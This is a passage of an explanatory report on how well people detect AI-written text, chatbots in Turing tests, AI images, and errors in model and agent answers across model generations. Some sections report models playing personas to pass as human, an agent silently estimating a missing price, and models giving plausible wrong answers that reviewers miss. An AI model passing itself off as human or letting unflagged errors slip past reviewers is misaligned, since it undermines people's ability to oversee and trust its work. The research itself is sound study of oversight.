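| GPT-4 | Which is the human's? | 1.10 | 0.70 | −1.11 | −0.76 |
| GPT-5 | Which is the AI's? | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | Which is the human's? | 0.27 | 0.35 | 2.01 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 was correct about 62% of the time when asked to find the AI's answer, but only about 30% of the time when asked to find the human's. It seems to have tended to pick the longer answer on both questions, which helped on the first and hurt on the second. It was also strongly biased toward whichever answer came first, picking it about three quarters of the time on the AI question.

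The usual conversion from d′ gives GPT-5 an accuracy of about 85%, but this is probably too low because each pair received so few judgements. With four judgements in each order and half a judgement added to every count, even a perfect reviewer would get a d′ of only 2.56. Allowing for this, GPT-5 was probably right about 90% of the time on both questions.

GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4, even though its pairs were harder to separate and people did worse on them. The size of the improvement is uncertain because neither model reviewed the other's pairs. GPT-5 was also judging its own writing, which may be easier for it to recognise than another model's. Tests on more than one kind of text are needed to show whether AI reviewers generally improve from one generation to the next.

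GPT-5's explanations were much less reliable than its choices. It mostly cited features it did use, but the alignment between explanation and choice was only 0.30 on both questions, lower than people's. GPT-5 described an analytical tone, readability and detail as signs of AI, but when choosing, it treated all three as signs of a human. Anyone learning detection from these explanations would learn some of the cues backwards.

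### Can two points make a trend?

The results establish that people's d′ fell between the two generations, but they don't show whether it would fall by the same amount or by the same proportion with a third. If it fell by the same amount, people would be right 54% of the time on the AI question and 39% on the human question. If it fell by the same proportion, they would be right 59% and 51% of the time.

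Both the model and the human answers changed between the two tests. The version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4 wrote its answers. Strachan and colleagues had excluded 13 participants from their whole study for apparently using a language model or for not answering the questions. Language model use by participants has probably become more common and harder to spot since then. If chatbots wrote some of the newer "human" answers, people would have scored worse even against an unchanged model. This probably explains little of the fall, though, because the classifier and GPT-5 could still tell the human answer from the model's in about nine pairs in ten. Showing old and new pairs to one group of reviewers in the same experiment would have ruled out changes in the reviewers as a cause.

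The test also used only eight stories. Each model wrote about 15 answers per story, and these probably resembled each other. The published intervals treat all the pairs as independent, so they are likely too narrow. Short explanations of a character's motives also leave little room for some of the differences that skilled readers use. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* found that the main gaps between human and AI text were in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. Because every answer in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 tests was correct, the results can't show whether people would miss more of GPT-5's mistakes.

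Part of the decline may come from a change in default style rather than in ability. The researchers didn't ask either model to imitate a person, and GPT-4's answers were easy to recognise largely because they were long. Asking GPT-4 for shorter answers might have made them much harder to recognise. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, prompts that explained how human and AI writing differ partly closed the gap between them in over half of the cases. Conversely, a more capable model that was wordier by default might be easier to recognise than GPT-5.

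## Conversations with chatbots: the Turing test series

In a Turing test, the reviewer chats by text with a partner who may be a person or an AI, and the AI tries to pass as a person. By contrast, the people who compared GPT-5's written answers with human ones couldn't question either author, and nobody had asked GPT-5 to sound human. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and predicted that by about 2000 an average reviewer would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the partner correctly after five minutes of questions.

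Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began running Turing tests on language models at the University of California San Diego in 2023. They have changed the models, prompts, participants and format over several rounds, so the results can't be compared directly.

### One partner at a time

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports the first round, which was run as a public online game. Volunteers recruited through social media chatted with one partner for up to five minutes, then judged whether it was a person or an AI. The analysis covers 4,730 games, 793 of them with a human partner.

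The researchers tried dozens of combinations of model, prompt and settings. Their most successful prompt described a sassy young person who types in lowercase, spells badly and isn't really trying to convince anyone. Reviewers judged GPT-4 to be human in 50% of games with this prompt and in 6% with the least successful one, although the 6% figure comes from only 18 games because the researchers used the better prompts more often. When they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from 1 to 0.7, the best prompt's rate dropped from 50% to 30%, but the rates for other prompts changed little.

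Jones and Bergen (2024) turned the game into a controlled experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, had each play once for five minutes, and gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 an adapted version of the best prompt from 2023. A later version under the same title, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), added a round in which undergraduates judged GPT-4o with the same prompt.

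All these models are now obsolete, but the results show why an AI's pass rate, the share of games in which reviewers judge it to be human, needs to be compared with the pass rate of real humans. For d′ in the table, a verdict of "AI" counts as a flag, so the detection rate is 100% minus the AI's pass rate and the false alarm rate is 100% minus the humans' pass rate.

| Round and reviewers | Model | AI judged human | Real people judged human | d′ |
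|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, volunteers | GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20% | 66% | 1.3 |
| 2023, volunteers | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% | 66% | 0.4 |
| 2024, Prolific | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 2024, Prolific | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.3 |
| 2025, undergraduates | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | −0.2 |

Jones and Bergen concluded in 2024 that people couldn't distinguish GPT-4 from a human, since its pass rate wasn't significantly different from 50%. But a 50% pass rate shows that reviewers are guessing only if they also judge half of the real people to be human. They judged real people human significantly more often than GPT-4, so as a group they could still tell the two apart slightly. GPT-4o's 77% pass rate is also less dramatic than it looks, because the undergraduates judged only 71% of real people to be human. They were right about 23% of the GPT-4o partners and 71% of the real ones, an average of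 47%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Choosing between a human and a chatbot

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, switched to Turing's original format, in which the reviewer has two chats side by side, one with a person and one with an AI, and must choose which is the person. The reviewer must pick exactly one, so a general readiness to call partners human no longer affects the score. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), gives the full results and adds a round with longer chats.

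The 2025 experiment had 126 psychology undergraduates, who earned course credit, and 158 paid participants from Prolific. Each person played eight games of up to five minutes, four as the reviewer and four as the human partner, and never learned whether their answers were right. The median chat had eight messages.

The researchers instructed every language model to convince the reviewer that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In the persona condition, they also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona and the two main models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study. For comparison, they included GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist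 by following simple rules.

| AI and prompt | Chosen as human by undergraduates | By online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Reviewers picked the real person 27% of the time when the alternative was GPT-4.5 with a persona, and 64% of the time when it had no persona. In UC San Diego's article about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can act human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do it.

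Undergraduates did better than online participants against every AI, by 19 points in the case of Llama with a persona. Jones and Bergen think this may be because students could ask each other about campus slang and places to eat. Undergraduates also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they did better with nearly every type of question, so their choice of questions probably explains little of the gap.

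### What accuracy below chance means

Reviewers were right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time, so they must have noticed a difference between it and people but usually mistaken the model for the person. On the single-item scale, their d′ was about −0.9 for GPT-4.5 and about 1.0 for ELIZA. These values are close in size, so reviewers separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as well as they separated ELIZA from people.

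Jones and Bergen argue that reviewers compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and AI systems behave. That idea may be out of date. A reviewer who expects an AI to be formal, wordy and eager to help will take blunt slang as a sign of a person. In the 2025 experiment, reviewers made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experiences, such as love or the feel of the wind, were among the least effective, probably because models' training data contains so much writing about them. Reviewers were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did, and those who did may have been more skilled.

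The AI may also exaggerate human traits. The human partners were ordinary people with no script, while GPT-4.5 played a character that the researchers had selected because it convinced people. Selecting this way can make an AI look more human to reviewers than a typical person does. Jones and Bergen suggest that real people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Bowkis and colleagues fear a similar effect on a larger scale from training on human approval, which also favours whatever reviewers fail to notice.

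Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that accuracy below 50% shows that the experiment was faulty, because a machine shouldn't be able to beat humans at being human. They object that participants alternated between roles, earned no bonus for correct answers and failed to catch ELIZA about a quarter of the time.

Low effort can't explain 27% accuracy, however, because careless answers pull accuracy towards 50%. A better objection is that each reviewer played several games. Someone who had met a stiff, formal AI in one game might look for stiffness in the next and miss an AI that used slang. The number of games played affected accuracy among online participants, but it had no significant effect among undergraduates, who picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students 69% of the time.

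Reviewers who can tell humans from chatbots but label them the wrong way round should be easier to correct than reviewers who see no difference, since feedback would show them their mistake. The 2025 experiment gave them no chance to learn this way. In the 2023 game, people became more accurate as they played more, although those who kept playing may also have been keener. Any improvement might disappear once the chatbot is given a different persona.

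Accuracy doesn't fall below chance in every recent test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finland in which judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. With so few games, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds.

### Why GPT-4o scored both 77% and 21%

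The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates how hard AI content has become to recognise with a study in which people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. The model, the figure and the length of the chat all match the undergraduate round by Jones and colleagues. In the 2025 experiment with pairs, also with five-minute chats, reviewers chose GPT-4o as the human only 21% of the time.

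The difference in format accounts for about 22 points of this 56-point gap. The undergraduates who judged one partner at a time had a d′ of −0.2. With the same d′ in a paired test, they would pick GPT-4o as the human about 55% of the time, because they could no longer call both partners human.

Most of the remaining 34 points probably come from the prompt, since GPT-4o had a persona in the first experiment and none in the second. An effect that large is plausible, because removing the persona lowered GPT-4.5's rate by 37 points within a single experiment. Differences between the student pools are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since the undergraduates in the experiment with pairs chose GPT-4o even less often, 17% of the time.

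Rahimov and colleagues varied both format and prompt with one model, a version of Llama 3.2 with only a billion parameters. Their reviewers were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, 29 to 41 for each combination. The table gives the share who were right.

| Prompt | One partner, two minutes | Human and AI side by side, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 68% | 93% |
| Persona | 44% | 71% |

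The persona lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points, and the side-by-side test raised it by 25 to 27. The second effect isn't due to the format alone, because reviewers in the side-by-side test also had more time, earned a bonus for a correct answer, and had a human partner who shared their interest in getting it right. In the one-partner test every partner was an AI, so that test's two figures are detection rates, and we don't know how many real people the reviewers would have called AI.

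The gap between model generations is often smaller than this. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4's pass rate was only 4 points above GPT-3.5's. In 2025, without a persona, GPT-4.5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o. The largest gap in the series was 36 points, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the best prompt in 2023, but GPT-3.5 played only 28 games with that prompt.

A chart that ignored prompt and format could therefore show almost any trend. The fair comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is 21% and 36%, from one experiment with neither model playing a persona. Plotting 77% for GPT-4o and 36% for GPT-4.5 would make the newer model look much easier to recognise, while plotting 21% and 73% would suggest a collapse in human detection.

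### ELIZA as an anchor

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that reviewers were paying attention. Because the program is old and simple, it can also serve as an anchor, which stays the same across studies so that their results can be put on one scale. If reviewers became much better or worse at the test between rounds, their scores against ELIZA should change.

| Round and reviewers | Format | ELIZA judged human | d′ (single-item scale) |
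|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, volunteers | One partner, up to 5 minutes | 22% | 1.2 |
| 2024, Prolific | One partner, 5 minutes | 22% | 1.2 |
| 2025, undergraduates | Pair, up to 5 minutes | 18% | 1.3 |
| 2025, Prolific | Pair, up to 5 minutes | 27% | 0.8 |
| 2026, Prolific | Pair, 15 minutes | 17% | 1.4 |

The d′ values vary about as much as chance would produce, since most are based on 100 or fewer ELIZA games. They give no sign that people were much worse at the task in any one round. This supports attributing the 27% accuracy against GPT-4.5 to the model and its persona rather than to an unusually poor group of reviewers.

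But ELIZA's steady scores don't guarantee that other scores are comparable across years. GPT-3.5 passed in 14% of games with the best prompt in 2023 and in 50% with an adapted version of that prompt in 2024. ELIZA stayed at 22%, and real people went from 66% to 67%. Some change affected GPT-3.5 but not ELIZA or the real people, perhaps the edits to the prompt, the new pool or an update to the model.

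One reason may be that people catch ELIZA and language models in different ways. In 2024, reviewers who identified ELIZA mostly mentioned that its replies were unnatural and didn't follow the conversation. Those who called a GPT model an AI said it was forcing a persona, too informal or lacking in personality. A reviewer could notice ELIZA's broken replies but miss a forced persona, so ELIZA is a better check of whether reviewers are paying attention than of whether they can detect newer models.

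ELIZA can also become more convincing without any change to its code. Some reviewers in 2023 thought it was too bad to be a current AI, and some in 2025 judged it to be the human because they didn't expect an AI to be sarcastic or rude. As people get used to polite, fluent chatbots, ELIZA may look less like an AI. This might be why it did about as well as GPT-4o did without a persona.

Jones and Bergen's 2026 round reused Llama 3.1 with the same persona as before, and an unchanged language model gives a closer point of comparison between rounds. The round had 205 Prolific participants and chats of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they replaced it with GPT-5, the newest model in the series. Reviewers chose GPT-5 as the human 59.3% of the time, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4.5 among Prolific participants in 2025.

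Reviewers did 16 points better against GPT-5 than against GPT-4.5, but they also improved against the two AIs that hadn't changed. Llama's rate fell from 64.7% to 55.6% and ELIZA's from 27.4% to 16.8%. Either drop could be chance, but together they suggest that the longer chats, or something else about the new round, helped reviewers by about 10 points against every AI. That leaves a difference of about 6 points between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which is too small to distinguish from chance with about 150 games for each.

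## AI-generated images, from early Midjourney to 2026

Nobody could run another Turing test on GPT-4.5 after OpenAI withdrew it. Old image generators are easier to retest because researchers can keep the images and show them to new viewers years later, alongside images from current models.

Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions, opened to the public in 2022. US adults identified images from its early models as AI-generated about 71% of the time, Luke Emberson and Amreeta Das report in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI on December 3, 2026. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, which they call close to chance.

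### Is 54% close to chance?

The wording describes a detection rate, so whether 54% is close to chance depends on how often the same people flagged real photographs. The table shows what the two detection rates would mean at three possible false alarm rates. The 26% and 41% figures come from large image tests run in 2024.

| False alarm rate | d′ for early Midjourney (71% flagged) | d′ for models since 2025 (54% flagged) | Accuracy for models since 2025, half the images real |
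|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.20 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 41% | 0.78 | 0.33 | 57% |
| 54% | 0.45 | 0.00 | 50% |

With a false alarm rate of 26%, people would still be clearly better than chance against the newest models.

The decline in detection is easier to interpret than its level. If viewers saw images from all the models shuffled together with one set of photographs, the same false alarm rate applies to every model and cancels out, so sensitivity (d′) fell by about 0.45 whatever that rate was. If each model had a separate survey, some of the decline could be due to people becoming less suspicious.

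In *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026), 33 high school art students judged six human artworks and six AI-generated ones. They identified half of the AI works, which Razak calls equivalent to random guessing. But they judged 59.8% of all the works correctly, so they must have recognised about 70% of the human works and mistaken only about 30% for AI. The detection rate alone is misleading here because the students labelled AI works as AI more often than they did human works.

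*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a result much closer to chance. Pavão took photographs of men and women from a public dataset and used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7. In a web game, 165 people judged 20 images at a time from a set of 120. They labelled 52% of the AI images and 44% of the real ones as AI-generated, so 54% of all their judgements were right. The Epoch AI analysis also gives a figure of 54%, but it measures something different.

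### Two larger tests from 2024

Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz showed players 15 images, one at a time. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements that 12,500 people made in the first week of August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time, which the researchers describe as only slightly better than flipping a coin.

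A coin flip isn't the best comparison because about two thirds of the images shown were AI-generated. A player who called every image AI would have scored about 68%, more than the real players did. Players flagged 63% of the AI images as AI, and the rounded totals imply that they flagged about 41% of the real photographs too. At those rates, they would have scored about 61% on an even mix of images.

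People did much better in an experiment that predates the training of intelligence analysts. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a public website. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion, which are diffusion models that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Visitors flagged 76% of the AI images and 26% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

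| Test | AI items flagged | Real or human-made items flagged | Accuracy with an even mix | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | 76% | 26% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Roca and colleagues | 63% | 41% | 61% | 0.6 |
| Razak (artworks) | 50% | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Pavão | 52% | 44% | 54% | 0.2 |

Razak's students flagged far fewer AI items than Microsoft's players did, but separated the two kinds almost as well.

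The gap between the two large tests is surprising because both used generators available in 2024, and Kamali and colleagues deliberately chose convincing images. Subject matter explains only part of the gap. Kamali and colleagues used only images of people, while Microsoft's quiz included landscapes, which are harder, but PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) gives the quiz's success rates as 65% for human faces and 59% for landscapes. Kamali and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed to recognise an obvious AI image, and their participants, visitors to a site about detecting fakes, may have been unusually interested in the task.

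They also excluded every image that more than 90% of viewers had judged correctly, which removed 68 AI images and four photographs. Putting these back would raise overall accuracy from about 75% to about 78%. The effect is small here, but the same rule could hide much of a trend across generations, because it removes the most images from the weakest generators.

### Scene, viewing time and selection

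A generator has more chances to make a visible mistake in a complex scene. In an experiment by Kamali and colleagues, viewers caught 72.7% of AI portraits, 77.2% of full-body pictures and 76.2% of posed groups, but only 73.4% of candid groups, the most complex scenes. The difference between portraits and posed groups was clearer among the most convincing images. About 16% of portraits were in the 10% of images that viewers found hardest to identify, compared with 3% of posed groups. A generator tested only on portraits would therefore look somewhat more realistic than one tested on a mixture.

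Kamali and colleagues found that viewing time also significantly affected accuracy. After the first five images, the website randomly limited each viewing to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. Pavão let people answer whenever they liked, and they took 7.3 seconds on average. Quick answers were close to chance, and slower ones were more accurate. This is weaker evidence that viewing time matters, because people who look longer may also be more careful or knowledgeable.

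*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies that recorded where people looked. It concluded that realistic synthetic media remained hard to identify even when people inspected it closely.

The choice of images may be the most important decision in a comparison of generators. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 AI images and kept 450 that didn't look obviously fake at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they ran a second phase with 482 images, at least 11 from each of 39 prompts, without picking the best ones. Selection significantly affected accuracy, which they took as a sign that the generators still depended on people to choose their most realistic output.

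Pavão also picked the most realistic of several attempts, reasoning that people who post AI images online do the same. This is a sensible way to estimate how often a determined forger would succeed, but it doesn't measure a generator's typical output. To track a trend across models, researchers need to use the same selection rule for each one. Otherwise a carefully chosen image from an old model could be harder to spot than a random image from a new one.

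The number of images also limits precision. Kamali and colleagues give an interval of 74 to 77% for average accuracy on AI images, which implies that individual images typically differed from the average by about 15 points. With ten such images per model, each model's detection rate would be uncertain by about 9 points either way, even with millions of viewers. With 100 images, the uncertainty would be about 3 points. Ten images per model would probably be enough to detect a drop from 71% to 54%, but not small differences between neighbouring models.

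### Older faces can be harder to spot

In Microsoft's quiz, faces made with one of the oldest methods, generative adversarial networks (GANs), fooled people most. This 2014 technique trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. Players missed the GAN faces 55% of the time, according to PetaPixel, while images from the newer DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion seemed easier to identify.

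Roca and colleagues warn that their quiz can't fairly rank generators, because they didn't use matching samples or equally realistic images from each one. They suggest style explains the result. The GANs had learned from ordinary, amateur-looking photographs, while developers had tuned the newer models to produce polished, studio-like pictures that the public had learned to recognise. GANs were good at faces but couldn't depict the range of scenes that diffusion models can, so the result doesn't mean the older method was better overall.

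The same expectations led people to misjudge real photographs. Of the more than 1,000 images in the quiz, only three had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real. The lowest rate, 12.6%, was for a picture of US troops in Afghanistan in which a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. If newer generators have moved from a polished look to a plainer one, that change in style could explain part of the decline in detection since early Midjourney, much as GPT-4's long answers made it easier to recognise than GPT-5.

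### Showing old images to new viewers

Most repeated surveys use new images and new people each time. The survey company Conjointly ran one survey in June 2023 and another in October 2024. Its report *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* says that people in the second survey correctly identified 51% of real photographs and 48% of AI images, roughly the same as guessing. Both figures were lower than in 2023, and the drop was larger for AI images.

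In its third survey, in September 2025, Conjointly showed 301 US adults six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports that detection was still poor, although 42% of respondents said they felt confident or extremely confident. The generators improved between these surveys, but the pictures and respondents changed too, so the results don't show how much of any decline in detection came from better models.

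Viewers' ability to detect AI-generated images can improve a lot. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment at the Australian National University in which some people trained to recognise AI-generated faces reached near-perfect accuracy. If the public picked up even part of this skill, its detection rate could hold steady while generators improved.

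Showing old images again can separate changes in viewers from changes in models. Suppose viewers in 2024 flag 76% of a set of AI images. In 2026, researchers mix those images with new AI images and the original real photographs, then show them to new viewers recruited in the same way. These viewers flag 82% of the old AI images and 54% of the new ones, with the same false alarm rate as before. Viewers have improved by 6 points on the old images, but their detection rate is 28 points lower on images from the newer models. Comparing 76% with 54% would show a fall of only 22 points, because the viewers' improvement offsets part of the drop caused by newer models.

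Researchers could do this now with the 2024 images, because Kamali and colleagues published their images, responses and code. They would need to remove judgements from people who had seen an image before, as the original experiment did for about 2% of judgements. To produce a fair sample from a new model, they would also need to know how the old images were made and chosen. Resulbegoviq and colleagues found that studies often poorly documented model versions, prompts and how outputs were selected.

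Testing every model only on today's viewers could exaggerate how much detection at release has declined. People have had years to learn what early Midjourney images look like, so a rate of 71% measured in 2026 could be higher than viewers managed when those images were new. The line would still show how hard each model's images are for people to detect now. But oversight depends more on detection at release, because reviewers have to judge a new model's work before they have learned what its output typically looks like.

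### A realistic picture and a correct plan

Images suit this kind of research because people can judge one in seconds. Viewers can sometimes identify an AI image by finding errors in it. Kamali and colleagues describe slack guitar strings, shadows that point in inconsistent directions and a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, all of which viewers can catch using ordinary knowledge of how objects work.

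Viewers might have nothing to find in an image without such mistakes. Error-detection tests differ because the flawed plans and answers contain real problems, and reviewers who do no better than chance are missing them.

Spotting a fake image also takes different knowledge from finding an error in a document. Most adults have spent their lives looking at faces and streets, but few can check a proof or a treatment plan, and the fact that exposes an error may not be in the document.

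## Telling right answers from wrong ones across model families

Few researchers have measured how people's ability to find AI mistakes changes from one model to the next. The best-known attempt, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, which are now obsolete. Its results do not establish that people spot fewer errors with each generation, although some readers interpreted them that way.

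### Thirty-two models and five kinds of task

Ten of the models were OpenAI's GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 to two versions of GPT-4. Ten were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. Developers had improved these three families by scaling models up with more parameters, data and computing power, and by "shaping" them with further training to follow instructions or satisfy human raters. Nine of the models existed both with and without shaping at the same size, which helps separate the effects of scaling and shaping.

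Zhou and colleagues used five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming, for example, the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as turning a patient's medical history into an alphabetical list of drugs

The researchers put every question to the models in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers were refusals, digressions and other replies that didn't address the question. They also surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed, and used the results to score each question's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to get it wrong.

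Larger and more heavily shaped models gave more correct answers, but they still got some easier questions wrong. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. The newer models also often gave a plausible wrong answer where an early model would have avoided the question. Readers can easily see that an early model has failed when it answers a sum with something that isn't a number, but a wrong number is harder to catch because it looks much like a right one.

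### What the human study showed

In a separate survey, participants from Prolific judged whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty at which either the models made no errors or people reliably caught them. They concluded that scaling and shaping had not produced one, even among easy questions. People frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. According to the news site Futurism, participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers.

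None of this shows that people got worse from one model generation to the next. The paper's main text doesn't name the models whose answers people judged, so its results can't give separate detection rates for GPT-3 and GPT-4. The researchers have published the survey responses, which someone may be able to separate by model.

Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* went further, saying that people using smarter chatbots are more likely to take the chatbots' confident errors at face value. Supporting that claim would require comparing how people judged errors from older and newer models.

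The shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly lets more errors past reviewers even if their detection rate stays the same. Suppose an early model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 60 and gets 10 wrong, while a later one gets 70 right, avoids 5 and gets 25 wrong. The later model answers more than twice as many questions correctly, but if reviewers catch 60% of the wrong answers from each, they miss 10 of its errors and only 4 of the early model's.

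According to notes on the researchers' code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, later models including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made errors on easy questions and seldom avoided questions they couldn't answer. The notes contain no mention of a new test of human reviewers.

### Reviewers who know the model is usually right

People who check a good AI system usually expect it to be right, and this may affect what they notice. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the research company Modulo Research, reports two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct.

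In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The instructions suggested ways to test the model, such as asking about each option separately and looking for contradictions. The model had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

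Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by accepting every answer it had given beforehand. But they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference.

According to the published counts, each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer, a detection rate of 37.5%. Judging from the overall accuracy, participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. These rates give a rough sensitivity (d′) of 0.6 and a criterion of +0.6, so participants were weak at spotting errors and reluctant to disagree with the model.

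The 37.5% figure (72 of 192 cases) overstates how well participants caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had apparently mixed up the answers, looked elsewhere, known the answer already or learned nothing useful from the chat. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it.

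Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were more often right when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They moved less towards the model's answers in general, so greater suspicion may explain at least part of the benefit. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

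The second experiment used long answers by GPT-4, which participants could check online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even in the wrong ones. An organisation therefore can't assume that an answer is sound just because a careful reviewer has researched it and feels surer of it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an unreliable chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. They suggest that people did well partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. On factual questions, those who kept talking to the chatbot after the first exchange were less likely to be right. If people catch errors mainly because they know things the model doesn't, they will catch fewer as models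 learn more. This is a plausible reason to expect a decline, but the researchers didn't measure whether detection fell across model generations.

Showing people a model's answer can make its errors harder to reject. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion still got only 28.9% of the questions right. Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict may be less risky. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

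### Checking what an agent did

An AI agent that uses a computer may take dozens of steps before it gives an answer, and any of them could contain a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and keeps a record of its actions with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all of them employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents.

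In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

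The second study used tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o had already completed. Participants judged whether the answers were right using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. When participants approved a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can misread a page while following a sensible plan.

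For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers by an agent running on GPT-5, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that accuracy rose because they marked two fewer correct answers as wrong with the new one.

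The new display did make participants more confident when they approved a wrong answer, from an average of 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Participants who caught an error did so in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. If the researchers had measured only speed and confidence, the new display would have seemed to improve oversight.

Across the three summaries in the second study, participants caught about 52% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, close to the 54% for GPT-5. The tasks, displays and participants differed, and people in the second study could also answer that they had too little information, which sometimes counted as correct. The similar rates therefore don't show that detection held steady between generations.

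### The same course with two models

A clean test would give similar reviewers the same error-detection task and change only the model generation. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this.

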